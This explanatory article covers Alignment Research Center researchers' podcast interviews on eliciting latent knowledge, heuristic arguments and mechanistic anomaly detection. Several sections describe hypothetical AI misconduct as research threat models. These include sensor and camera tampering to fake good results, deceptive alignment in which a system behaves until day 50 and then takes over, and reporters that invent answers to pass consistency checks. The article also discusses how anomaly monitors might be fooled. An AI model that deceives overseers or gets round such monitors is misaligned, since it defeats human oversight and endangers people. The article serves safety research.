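# Podcast Interviews with Alignment Research Center Researchers on Latent Knowledge and Heuristic Arguments

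## The Alignment Research Center's theory work and the interviews about it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*, Paul Christiano announced it on 27 April 2021, shortly after leaving OpenAI, where he had led alignment research since 2017. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session a few days later, Christiano said he made the move largely because he wanted to do conceptual and theoretical work. He also gave even odds that someone could develop an algorithm for aligning powerful systems that looks, on paper, as though it should simply work, and said that most people around him doubted it.

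Christiano later joined the US government as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates his appointment to 16 April 2024. He returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director. Jacob Hilton, a set theorist by training who had held that post, stayed on as vice-president of research, and ARC's staff page lists both among its five full-time researchers. In September 2026 Christiano also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company OpenAI Group PBC. According to the foundation, he sits on its Safety and Security Committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He is still a senior technical adviser at CAISI, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from all model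 evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

Mark Xu, the other ARC theorist with a long interview on record, co-wrote the two texts that the interviews draw on most. He is no longer listed on the staff page.

### A diamond in a vault

The earlier of those texts, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), poses the problem of how to train a model to report what it has inferred about the world when its ordinary outputs do not show it. It also describes many failed attempts to solve this problem, which is known as ELK.

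Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards one diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a trained predictor that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage people should like.

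The search therefore selects plans that produce good footage, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture can score as well as one that stops the thief. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and his co-authors did not want to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might fool all the cameras at once. They also thought that an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system already has a problem.

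To predict correctly what a tampered camera will show, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal computation. So the natural first attempt is to add a second output, the reporter, which shares that computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The owner trains the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and anyone can spot its attempts at tampering. The owner then hopes that the reporter will still answer truthfully in cases where people aren't sure.

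The hope can fail because two different reporters would pass this training. Suppose the predictor uses a Bayes net, a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which, and people use a different one. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". One reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's points and converts its position into the person's terms. The other, the human simulator, uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

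| What happens | Label from a person | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | "Yes, still there" | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | "No" | No | No |
| A thief takes it after clumsy tampering | "No" | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering nobody could spot | "Yes" (wrong) | No | Yes |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. Write $h(x)$ for the label on case $x$, $r(x)$ for the reporter's answer and $D$ for the set of training cases:

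$$L(r)=\sum_{x\in D}\ell\big(r(x),h(x)\big)$$

If $D$ holds only cases like the first three rows, both reporters match $h(x)$ everywhere, so their losses are identical and the data don't favour the honest one. The reporters differ on the fourth row, but nobody can label it correctly. If such a case enters the training set with the label "yes", it raises the direct translator's loss. Christiano and colleagues point out that the human simulator, which also copies human mistakes, is in a sense the right way to reproduce the labels, because a human made them.

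ARC's method is a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who looks for a possible world in which the strategy fails. That world need not be likely. The breaker can suppose that the predictor runs a tidy Bayes net, even if no real network does, and a strategy meant for the worst case has to handle it because a predictor could work this way. The argument therefore shows only that training *could* settle on the human simulator. ARC says it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent (the usual procedure for adjusting a network's weights) would actually find. For small test problems, such as a grid world with a robber and a pushable diamond, ARC later said it saw little reason to expect the human simulator to be the easier one to learn.

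A contest for solutions drew proposals that try to distinguish a reporter that answers truthfully from a human simulator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists among its honourable mentions the idea of pairing a world in which the diamond is safe with one in which a thief has hacked the camera to show the same footage. The human simulator must give the same answers in both, so a training signal could favour reporters whose answers differ between the two worlds.

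### Counting twin primes without a proof

ARC had hoped for significant progress on ELK, or at least a clear sense of why it is hard, by the end of 2022. By then much of its effort had gone into a question that looks far removed from vaults. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, took up the kind of reasoning that mathematicians use when they cannot prove something but can still work out what the answer ought to be. A heuristic argument, in this sense, is a step-by-step deduction that gives a best estimate and stays open to revision. Its main ingredient is the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until somebody notices a reason to think otherwise:

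$$\mathbb{E}[XY]\approx\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

The authors credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the rule in nearly this form. They also borrow his example of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The question is how many such pairs there are below one million.

Start with the prime number theorem, by which a number near $x$ is prime with a chance of about $1/\ln x$. Near a million that is roughly one in fourteen. Nothing is yet known about how the primality of $x$ bears on the primality of $x+2$, so presume that the two are independent and multiply the chances to get $1/(\ln x)^2$. Adding this up over the whole range gives the first estimate:

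$$\int_2^{10^6}\frac{dx}{(\ln x)^2}\approx 6{,}247$$

(The paper uses a shortcut, $N/(\ln N)^2$, which gives only 5,239 here because it treats small numbers as though primes were as rare among them as they are near a million. The difference fades, in proportion, as $N$ grows.)

Now look for ways in which the two events are related. The largest comes from the number 2. If $x$ is an odd prime, then $x+2$ is odd as well, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random, so the estimate doubles. The number 3 pulls the other way. Under independence, the chance that 3 divides neither $x$ nor $x+2$ would be $\frac23\times\frac23=\frac49$. In fact only one remainder out of three avoids both, so the chance is $\frac13$, and the estimate has to shrink by a factor of $\frac34$. In general each odd prime $p$ contributes

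$$\frac{1-2/p}{(1-1/p)^2}$$

which is $\frac{15}{16}$ for 5, $\frac{35}{36}$ for 7, and closer and closer to 1 after that. Multiplied together with the initial 2, the factors come to about 1.32, and the estimate rises to about 8,248. The true count is 8,169. A first guess that was 24% too low has become one that is 1% too high, and at no point did anyone have to list the twin primes.

*Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes* (Brent, 2014) reports computational evidence that a random model with these corrections describes twin primes even better than the corresponding model describes the primes themselves, so this range is not just a lucky one.

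However, the estimate did not improve at every step. Correcting for 2 alone was valid, but it moved the estimate to 12,494, further from the truth than where it began. Christiano and colleagues expect that with any method of this kind, however good, a sound argument can make an estimate worse until another argument balances it.

### What a proof has that an estimate lacks

The same reasoning leads to a much bolder claim. The expected number of twin primes grows without limit as the range grows, so if we again presume independence, there are infinitely many of them with probability 1. Applied to pairs $x$ and $x+1$, the argument at first gives the same result, which is wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability accounts for chance variation in which numbers are prime, but not for the possibility that the person making the argument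 has overlooked something.

A heuristic argument only has to account for the relationships people have noticed so far, whereas a proof has to rule out any they have missed. Heuristic arguments are therefore usually much easier to find, but a newly noticed relationship can suddenly overturn one. They also differ from experiments, such as counting twin primes up to a million and extrapolating, because they give a reason for the pattern as well as describing it.

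A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns "true", "false" or "no verdict". ARC wants a counterpart for heuristic arguments, called a heuristic estimator. It would take a statement and any number of heuristic arguments and always return a number, even when given no arguments. It has to accept several arguments at once because none of them is final. If Alice has a reason to raise the estimate and Bob has a reason to lower it, the estimator must combine the two.

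Nobody had such a program in 2022. The paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have, including that its estimates add up properly, that irrelevant arguments don't change them, and that it can take account of ordinary proofs. ARC knew of no estimator with all six. A simple estimator that returns the midpoint of whatever bounds people have proved fails to add up properly. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each either 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The estimator then gives ½ to each of the four possible combinations of $A$ and $B$. Exactly one combination must hold, so the four estimates should sum to 1, but they sum to 2.

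The scope of informal heuristic arguments is easier to judge. Christiano, Neyman and Xu sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three-quarters of the conjectures. They tell readers not to take the figure too seriously. That caution is right, because they hoped to find convincing arguments and judged for themselves whether they had.

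Their most suggestive example for AI is SHA-256, a standard circuit that scrambles data into 256 bits. The question is whether any 256-bit input makes it output all zeros. If one treats the inputs to each operation as independent and works through the circuit, every output bit behaves like a fair coin toss. Any one input then has a $2^{-256}$ chance of giving all zeros, and since there are $2^{256}$ inputs, the chance that at least one does is about $1-1/e$, or 63%. Running the circuit on samples would be hopeless for this question, but reasoning from its structure gives an estimate in a few lines. The example is relevant to AI because a neural network is also a long series of arithmetic operations.

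### How the vault leads to the primes

The goal of ELK is to get honest reports from a model, but training on human answers cannot guarantee them. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes taking a set of cases in which the diamond appeared on camera because it was there, finding out why the model predicted that appearance, and checking whether the same explanation holds in each new case. Normally the picture stays steady because light keeps bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture still looks steady, but that explanation no longer holds.

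The plan needs a definition of "cause" that a computer can apply to a network's weights. Proof is too strict, because ARC does not expect anyone to be able to prove that a complicated model's weights make predicted objects persist from one moment to the next. Heuristic arguments are its candidate for something weaker that would still suffice. ARC has also named an alternative, causal scrubbing, a method from the research group Redwood Research. The plan therefore depends on there being some workable notion of explanation, but not on the 2022 paper in particular.

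### The interviews

Most of the spoken record comes from three podcasts. Christiano gave two interviews to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, before ARC existed. In a transcript of the first, now on Hugging Face, host Robert Wiblin says it lasted almost four hours. Daniel Filan interviewed Christiano (Filan, 2021) and Xu (Filan, 2023) on AXRP, a podcast about research into existential risk from AI. Xu's interview lasts more than two hours, according to the chapter list in AXRP (2023). Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Christiano for the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023 and again in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Days before the second conversation, the newest post on ARC's blog was about the matching sampling principle, ARC's aim that an estimate deduced from a network's structure be as accurate as one from running the network on samples with the same amount of compute.

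| Date | Speaker | Programme | Length | Main subject | Nearest ARC text on its theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 and 2019 | Christiano | 80,000 Hours, nos. 44 and 62 | Almost 4 hours (no. 44) | AI's effect on the century; progress in machine learning and alignment | None: ARC dates from 2021 |
| 2 December 2021 | Christiano | AXRP, no. 12 | – | Existential risk from AI and techniques to reduce it | *Eliciting latent knowledge*, December 2021 |
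| 27 July 2023 | Xu | AXRP, no. 23 | Over 2 hours | Detecting unusual mechanisms; heuristic arguments | *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, November 2022 |
| October 2023 | Christiano | Dwarkesh Podcast | Over 3 hours | Timelines, takeover, safety policies and ARC's research | *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, November 2022 |
| 16 November 2026 | Christiano | Dwarkesh Podcast | 99 minutes | Near-term takeover risk, security at AI companies and the case for a pause | Blog post on the agenda and the matching sampling principle, 2026 |

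## Christiano's interviews before the latent knowledge report, 2018 to 2021

ELK grew partly out of a dilemma that Christiano described three years before the ELK report, while he was still at OpenAI. In episode 44 of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions* (October 2018), he imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or reject it because they don't understand it. If they always reject such designs, they permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do.

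That might be bearable if everyone did the same. But Christiano thought competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there was a problem at all, because people who go slowly lose out to people who don't. (He then softened this a little and guessed that without competition the problem might be a third as large, since most people would still want nicer things sooner.)

His solution in 2018 was iterated amplification. A person trains a weak AI, and once the AI is about as capable as the person, several copies of it help the person judge the next version. Christiano hoped that the person and the copies together would always stay ahead of the system they were training, so that it would never present them with an argument they couldn't follow. He returned to the programme in 2019 for episode 62, two years before ARC existed.

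### Judging plans by their results

He discussed the other choice, approving a plan and seeing how it turns out, in AXRP's episode 12, "AI Existential Risk", which came out days before the ELK report. He told Filan to expect a big write-up in early 2022, slightly later than the report actually appeared. Suppose an AI writes his emails. If he scores each draft before it goes out, he may judge worse than the AI, which could have learned from a hundred billion emails which ones get a response. If he waits for the reply, he can judge about as well as the AI can, and after three years he can ask what all the emails did for the friendship. However, the longer he waits, the more opportunity the AI has to manipulate whatever he bases his score on.

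Christiano also compares AI systems to employees who care only about good performance reviews. A manager who catches one faking a week's numbers can start to look back over a month, which exposes every kind of cheating the manager has seen so far. The manager can fix each later failure by lengthening the review period again. Eventually the only deception that still works is the kind that people never discover, or discover when they no longer control the reviews. Nobody will have seen a failure like that before, so it would be hard to persuade people to give up useful systems for fear of it.

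### A village in front of the camera

People could judge plans they don't understand by having an AI predict a video of the future each plan leads to, then picking the video they like most. Christiano used this as his example of the best anyone could do at the time, and it scared him. If nine of the videos are incomprehensible and one makes perfect sense, people will pick the one that makes sense. The AI may have made the world comprehensible, or it may have made only the video comprehensible.

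In Christiano's picture of the bad case, the future is terrible, but the AI has built a nice little village in front of the camera and makes sure the camera never turns away. Like the predictor in the vault, the AI must internally represent what it is keeping off camera. He thought finding that information was a modest goal for interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, and he saw few other credible approaches.

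Christiano's own plan was to separate what a model has learned from how it uses that knowledge. In an easy case, the model starts with some facts, applies rules of inference to derive more, and then searches for an action that, according to those facts, gets its reward button pressed. Only the last step is objectionable, so one could instead train the model to output its facts for people to check one by one. Someone who has seen the facts up to step $n-1$ is in a good position to judge the one at step $n$. People could then use the facts to score possible actions and train an AI on the scores. As Christiano said, no real network is this tidy.

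### Atoms, cats and dogs

The separation is much harder when the model's facts are about things people have no words for. Christiano had spent the previous three to six months on this case. For example, humans divide the world into people, cats and dogs, while the model represents it as atoms bouncing around. The model can search for the action that leaves the fewest atoms in the room, but nothing in its description of the world corresponds to a request for the action that makes the humans happy.

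The problem is easy to miss because the model can still carry on a conversation about happy humans. It predicts what a camera will record, including people looking at a cat and saying that it's a cat. If people now label scenes "cat" or "dog" and train the model to answer questions, it could learn to report either whether there is a cat or whether a human would say there is one. As in the vault, the labels fit both. In the second case, a search for plans that make humans happy will accept plans that only make them look happy on camera, as in the village.

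### Scoring the reason for an answer

ARC searched for a way to translate descriptions in terms of atoms into descriptions in terms of cats, using a score that depends on more than how well the answers match people's. On AXRP, Christiano went through the candidates quickly and mostly told Filan only that they weren't good enough. The ELK report gives the reasons.

One candidate is to prefer a simple translation, but Christiano and colleagues point out that this can favor the human simulator over the direct translator. The direct translator may seem simpler because it looks up the cat in the model, while the human simulator has to reproduce everything a person would think on seeing the footage. But the direct translator gets more complicated as the model's description of the world gets further from ours, and the human simulator only has to be as complicated as a person. With enough layers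 between atoms and cats, the human simulator becomes simpler.

Preferring fast translations has a similar problem, though *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* presents it as more promising. The model has already worked out what is going on, and the direct translator may be able to reuse that work however large the model becomes. Training would favor the direct translator if the questions were hard enough to make simulating a person slow, but nobody knows how to guarantee that they are.

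Consistency checks use questions that people can't answer individually. People may not know whether A is true or whether B is, but if they know that A and B can't both be true, they can penalize a model that asserts both. The counterexample is a reporter that works out which checks people can run and makes up answers that pass them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such answers always exist, because otherwise the checks alone would reveal the truth. They call their argument very far from watertight.

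Christiano told Filan that most of the time had gone into a further step, looking at *why* a model passes a check. People expect that where there is a bark there is probably a dog, and the model's answers should follow the same pattern. Christiano wanted the score to depend on what causes the pattern. In his extreme case, a single weight in the network makes the two answers go together, which is about as simple as a reason can be. A complicated correlation in the input would be a worse reason. In another version, the score is better when the reason depends on fewer facts about the input or the network.

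A single weight might indicate honesty. If one weight connects the model's variable for the dog to its variable for the sound, the direct translator reproduces the pattern without extra work, while the human simulator has to produce it by working out what a person would conclude from each scene. But people also believe that dogs bark, so a good simulation of a person may contain a similarly simple link. Christiano admitted that none of these scores quite worked.

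Even so, this is close to the idea of heuristic arguments. Suppose a model reports a bark in 10% of scenes and a dog in 10%. If the answers were independent, they would occur together in 1% of scenes. If they occur together in 8%, something has to account for the other seven percentage points. A heuristic argument would first presume independence and then correct the estimate using something in the network, much as the estimated count of twin primes is corrected for divisibility by 2. Scoring a reason requires writing it down and measuring how much of the pattern it explains. Christiano didn't offer a general way to do either in this interview, and finding one became the subject of much of ARC's later work.

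A theorem now supports his decision to look beyond a model's answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, 2026) proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even when the training feedback is perfect. Such training might still usually work, and the theorem doesn't show that a score for reasons would do any better.

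### The Eiffel Tower and the reference manual

By 2021 Christiano thought that iterated amplification, his answer to the accelerator, was limited, like several related methods, by its dependence on what the non-profit Ought called the factored cognition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people can break any task into simpler pieces, and those into simpler pieces still, though doing so may take a very long time. The related methods include debate, in which AIs argue about the right answer so that a person can judge it, and recursive reward modelling, in which AIs that have learned easier tasks help people to score harder ones.

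If the person and the assistants are at least as smart as the system they are about to train at every stage, then anything the final system can do breaks down into things its assistants could do. Those break down in the same way, stage by stage, into things a person can do alone.

The question "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" can't be broken into simpler parts. Somebody has to go and look or, Christiano adds, maybe run a simulation of Earth from the dawn of time. Gradient descent puts many facts like this into a network's weights. A large enough team of people could also learn them by going through all the training data, so learning does break down into pieces, but the trained system can't necessarily perform those pieces. It may have the tower's height stored in its weights and still be unable to look it up. The methods need every piece to be a task the system can do, so they can't reach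 this kind of knowledge.

Christiano's alternative was imitative generalization, which he described to Filan as a search for a reference manual. Ordinarily, gradient descent adjusts a network until it is good at, say, predicting the next word of a web page. Here it adjusts a manual instead. People take everything in the manual as true and make the prediction themselves, and the manual's score is how well they do. If $z$ is the manual, and $P_H(y\mid x,z)$ is the probability that people who trust $z$ give to the correct word $y$ after the text $x$, the search looks for

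$$z^*=\arg\max_z\sum_{(x,y)}\log P_H(y\mid x,z)$$

The height of the tower should end up in the manual, because people who have it make better predictions. They can then use the manual for whatever they like, and nobody has to train an agent with aims of its own. (People couldn't possibly try out that many manuals, so in the ELK report's version a model learns to predict what they would do with each one.)

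Christiano said that if the manual has to be in text, "you're completely screwed". A network with a billion weights might run a simulation of atoms, and searching for a manual that contains a billion numbers is much harder than searching for the network. An image classifier might associate a particular kind of curve with books, and that association takes many more words to describe than weights to store. People who had the simulation could say where the atoms are but not where the humans are.

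The manual therefore leads back to atoms and cats, which is how Christiano first came to the problem, according to Christiano and colleagues. He started out fearing that gradient descent would produce a competent agent with its own aims. He hoped to learn what the agent knows without creating it, then realized that people might not be able to use that knowledge.

### Inventing a failure and designing for it

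Christiano told Filan that he had mostly written code until about a year before the interview, but now just stared at whiteboards. He began by making up a story in which an AI tries to kill everyone even though its makers have used every existing technique. The story includes a few lines of code that a network might run, facts about the world that make this code perform well, and an assumption about training, very often that gradient descent can find the simplest program that achieves a given loss. For example, the code might loop over actions until it finds one that puts smiling faces on camera, in a world where the easiest way to do that is to kill everyone and hold up pictures of smiles.

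He then reduces the story to the fewest elements that still lead to disaster and designs an algorithm for that one case. The algorithm is usually a new objective for gradient descent, with a description of the better program he hopes it will find. In the example, the better program would output everything the model has inferred about the world, including the fact that the humans are dead. He then looks for a new story. He would eventually have to merge the algorithms into one that handles every case, but he considered this "mostly a formality" for the time being.

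He was, in his own words, pretty lax about how plausible the stories were. The builder-breaker game in the ELK report follows the same routine and also tolerates unlikely stories, but its rules are stricter. The builder may object that the breaker's story is inconsistent. The breaker has to show that the model gave an unambiguously wrong answer, understood the question, and had the information to answer correctly.

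### What Christiano said and what ARC wrote

The AXRP transcript doesn't use the name ELK or the phrase "latent knowledge". It doesn't name the two reporters either, although the cat example contains both. Christiano talks about a "correspondence" or "translation" between two ways of thinking, and the ELK report calls the search for it ontology identification. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty in much the same terms he had used on the podcast, as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

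Several proposals exist only in writing. One penalises a reporter for waiting until the model has worked out what the camera will show, because the model should represent a theft before it represents the footage. The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal, so the model can predict what people will believe before it can predict what is true. Another proposal penalises reporters that would work with many models, because direct translation depends on the details of one model while simulating a person does not. A dishonest reporter can avoid the penalty by memorising its own model and giving nonsense answers for any other.

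The ELK report also gives a more general argument than the Eiffel Tower example against relying on people and their AI assistants to keep up. Even if the assistants are perfectly honest, training one that can explain why a protein folds in a particular way may take far more computation than training a network that predicts the fold.

On AXRP, Christiano says that most of the effort has gone into scoring the reasons behind a model's answers. The ELK report treats this as one of several leads, discusses it in an appendix, and warns that it will probably run into philosophical problems that alignment researchers have worked on for years. In December 2021, the podcast was a better indication than the report of what ARC would work on next.

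Christiano spoke more frankly in conversation about why he did this work and what might make him stop. He guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, but he wasn't sure how bad an AI takeover would be. He said the resulting future might be half as good as one in which humans choose, and that he would work on other risks if he thought it would be good enough. He also found it fairly plausible that a competent team that cared about alignment could succeed with existing techniques, in which case he should probably be helping to put them into practice.

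Christiano gave the theory the same even odds as when he founded ARC, this time for an algorithm that makes something like deep learning safe. In the ELK report he also gave even odds that ELK has a worst-case solution, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. If a safe algorithm needs a solution to ELK, the two even odds are consistent only if he expected everything else to be easy, so it is probably best to treat both as rough. He told Filan that if the theory wasn't going anywhere, he would pretty much know by the end of 2022 and could wind it down.

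## Mark Xu on detecting unusual mechanisms, July 2023

Mark Xu began his interview with Filan by describing a widget factory. The owner may not know every way a widget can be bad, but most widgets are good, so the owner can measure each one and refuse to sell any that are more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. People who deploy an AI system are in a similar position, except that they may not be able to trust their measurements. An AI that killed everyone could also hack the heartbeat sensors and cameras, so a last survivor locked in a box with access to every sensor on Earth couldn't tell that anything was wrong.

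ARC therefore wants to look for odd reasoning instead of odd results, an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. People check that a system behaves well on a training set, record the kinds of reasoning it uses there, and take it offline if it starts to reason in some other way.

Filan pointed out that detecting unusual mechanisms is meant to solve two problems that alignment researchers usually separate. The first is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training and stops when it can get away with it. The second is an AI that tampers with sensors so that they show good results. Xu hoped the two problems were less different than people think. In both, the AI no longer chooses its actions by the mechanism it used in training, so one detector might catch both. He was less clear about what happens after a detection, but he usually pictured people retraining the system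 on the case that triggered it.

### Day 50

Filan offered a counterexample in which an AI makes the same plan every day, to behave until day 50 and then take over the world. Each day it looks up the date and follows the plan. On day 50, it may be reasoning exactly as it did on the days it behaved.

Xu's answer depends on what an explanation has to contain. Say that training covers days 1 to 40 and people go on using the system until day 60. The system checks whether the day $d$ is less than 50. If so, it behaves, and otherwise it kills everyone. Now somebody has to explain to a sceptic why it killed nobody in training. The sceptic reads the program, sees the murderous branch and asks why it never ran. The explanation has to go like this:

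1. On every training day, the check "$d<50$" came out true.
2. When the check comes out true, the system behaves.
3. So the system killed nobody in training.

On day 50 the check comes out false. Line 1 then fails, and the alarm goes off even if nobody knows what the other branch does.

The dates are new from day 41 onwards, so a detector that looked only at the inputs might go off nine days early and then fail to flag day 50. The explanation relies on only one fact about the date, that it is before day 50, so it still holds on days 41 to 49.

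Xu's rule is to flag anything that was constant in training and later changes, but he immediately recognized that this flags too much. For example, a system trained before 2024 has never seen that year, so the rule would flag the harmless change of date on New Year's Day. Filan added that a new year can affect a lot of a model's behaviour. Bing's chatbot, Sydney, had argued with users who insisted that it was 2023.

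### A million clean samples

Xu splits the problem in two because how much false alarms matter depends on where the new cases come from. In the easier half, new cases come from the same distribution as the training set. For example, an AI might have a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone each time it runs. People collect a million samples in which it does nothing bad, list every mechanism it used, and flag any new run that uses a mechanism not on the list.

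A million clean samples already limit how often the AI can misbehave. If it did so three times in a million, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. The same reasoning limits false alarms. Suppose the AI uses some harmless mechanism with probability $p$ on each sample. It causes a false alarm on the next sample only if it was absent from all $n$ training samples and then turns up:

$$p\,(1-p)^n\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{e\,n}\approx 0.37\times10^{-6}\quad\text{for } n=10^6$$

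Common mechanisms are already on the list, and very rare ones hardly ever come up. Xu put the false alarm rate at about one in a million, and people can lower it by collecting more samples.

However, the bound applies to each mechanism separately, and the false alarms add up. In its post on the method, the Alignment Research Center describes a hypothetical model with a billion equally important reasons to predict that an object will stay where it is. After a million samples, 99.9% of new cases would still involve a reason that isn't on the list. Xu's figure therefore holds only if the model reuses a fairly small number of mechanisms. Even then, if the AI misbehaves once in a billion runs, there will be about a thousand false alarms for every real one. Xu proposes that people carefully inspect each flagged case and add the harmless ones to the list.

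He also has to assume that the million samples are clean. He later called this complicated and suggested comparing the trained AI with a randomly initialised one, which is too incoherent to hack anything.

The harder half is distribution shift. Past samples no longer limit how often something new will happen, and sometimes people need the AI to do something new. If a meteor is heading for Earth, they want the AI to try something crazy to deflect it, even though that plan isn't on the list. They don't want the AI to decide that now is the time for a robot rebellion because the humans will be distracted, which isn't on the list either.

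### The coup

Filan doubted that even the easier half was easy. He gave the example of somebody in Russia who had recently started something like a coup and called it off after 24 hours. An AI working as a journalist might not see anything like that in its first million samples. If the detector flags the event, the AI can't do its job, but if the detector lets it through, it might also let through something terrible.

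Xu replied that a journalist who looks at what the cameras show and writes it up is still doing the same thing, just as a program that has learned to add uses the same algorithm on larger numbers. The alarm should go off if the journalist starts to make things up, or pretends out of loyalty to Russia that the coup never happened. Xu called this reply "a bit shakier" than the next one he had in mind, and admitted that his idea of "doing the same thing" was vague.

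So Filan replaced the journalist with the Russian military command, which suddenly has to decide what to do about part of its own army. Similarly, someone learning chess has to think about tempo and position for the first time. Both can be said to reason in the usual way only in a sense so broad that it also covers an AI that waits until it can take over and then does. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection".

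Later in the interview, Xu partly answered this by explaining that the detector looks for *any* heuristic argument that explains 99.9% of the variation in the model's behaviour during training but fails on the new case. A broad explanation that the AI is biding its time would cover day 50, but the explanation based on the date check wouldn't, and one failure is enough to set off the alarm. This makes the detector harder to fool, but it doesn't help with the military command, because some explanation will also fail to cover its new thinking.

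### For the normal reason, for any reason

Xu's other reply was to monitor less of the AI. In the vault example, one part of the system proposes an action, another predicts what the cameras will show, and a third checks the predicted picture for a diamond. Filan asked what happens if the devil turns up and the AI has to beat him at chess to keep the diamond. Xu first hoped the chess wouldn't count as a new mechanism, but said this was "kind of iffy" because he didn't really know what he meant by mechanism. He then suggested leaving the part that proposes actions out of the monitoring.

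Filan objected that somebody would have to find these parts inside a trained network or build the network that way. Xu said he was imagining neither. His detector would need its own predictor, as good as the AI's. To explain how anyone would know it was that good, he said "something, something, ELK, something". He didn't find this version particularly plausible and suggested moving on.

Xu then moved on to a version in which the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, which is that it is there. It may be there for any reason, including a chess game with the devil.

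Xu makes this precise with two sensors, a camera and a scale. In training, the diamond is there half the time, so each sensor reports a diamond half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report a diamond a quarter of the time. Instead, both do so half the time because they are detecting the same diamond, a correlation like the one between barks and dogs in Christiano's example. Each sensor also misfires occasionally, but the two almost never misfire at the same time.

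Suppose that in a million training cases, both sensors report a diamond 500,100 times, 500,000 because it is there and 100 because both misfire. An explanation that ignores double misfires still covers 99.98% of those reports, more than Xu's 99.9%. If an AI now tampers with both sensors, that explanation does not cover what happened at all.

The detector therefore looks for an explanation that works well enough in training and accounts for each sensor's report in the new case, but not for both reports together, and it raises an alarm if it finds one. Filan asked whether he had misheard, since two sensors that each report a diamond obviously both do. Xu agreed that the idea sounds absurd. The method works only if the estimator treats the link between the sensors as a separate item that it can leave out.

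His last example has five levers that cost a dollar each to pull. A robber is coming, and there were no robbers in training.

| Plan | Cost | Why the camera reports a diamond | Why the scale does | Does the explanation have to link them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levers 1, 2 and 3 | $3 | A wall stops the robber, so the diamond is there | The same diamond | Yes, training depended on that link |
| Levers 4 and 5 | $2 | Lever 4 turns it on | Lever 5 turns it on | No |

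A search for the easiest plan would turn up tampering, but if the plan also had to pass the test, the search would turn up building the wall, even though nobody built one in training.

Before the levers came up, Filan asked about an AI that is good at getting what it wants. If it wants both sensors to report a diamond, that one fact explains both reports, so the tampering also has a common cause. Xu replied that the explanation has to be more detailed, because the AI still had to do something to each sensor, but he wasn't sure how accurate this was. Alignment Research Center's post gives a clearer answer. An explanation must include the link from the diamond to the *agreement* between the sensors' readings. It may also include a robber as the cause of each reading but leave out the link from the robber to their agreement, because nothing in training required that link.

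A good fake diamond looks like a harder case because a single object would produce both the camera and scale readings, as a real diamond does. Neither Xu nor the post discusses this case with two sensors.

### Junk gates and chosen evidence

Filan also asked why ARC needed a new kind of estimator. Maximum entropy is a standard way to reason from a few known facts by choosing the most uncertain probability distribution that fits them. Xu's main objection to it was that irrelevant computation can change the answer. For example, suppose a circuit passes on two bits, $A$ and $B$, each of which should be 1 half the time, and someone adds a gate that computes "$A$ and $B$" but whose output is never used. If the gate's own uncertainty counts too, maximum entropy pushes the gate's output towards 50/50, which requires changing the distribution of the inputs.

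Xu recalled that the inputs rise to "0.6 or whatever" and become slightly correlated. One way to get this result is to maximise

$$H(A,B)+H(A\wedge B)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the measure of uncertainty. Each input then rises to 0.58. The gate gives 1 with probability 0.37, when independent inputs would make it 0.33. (Maximising the entropy of the whole circuit's state wouldn't do this, because $A$ and $B$ already fix the gate's output. Xu's objection works against methods that count the gate separately.) He wanted reasoning to go forwards from premises, so that nobody could change the premises by adding junk at the end.

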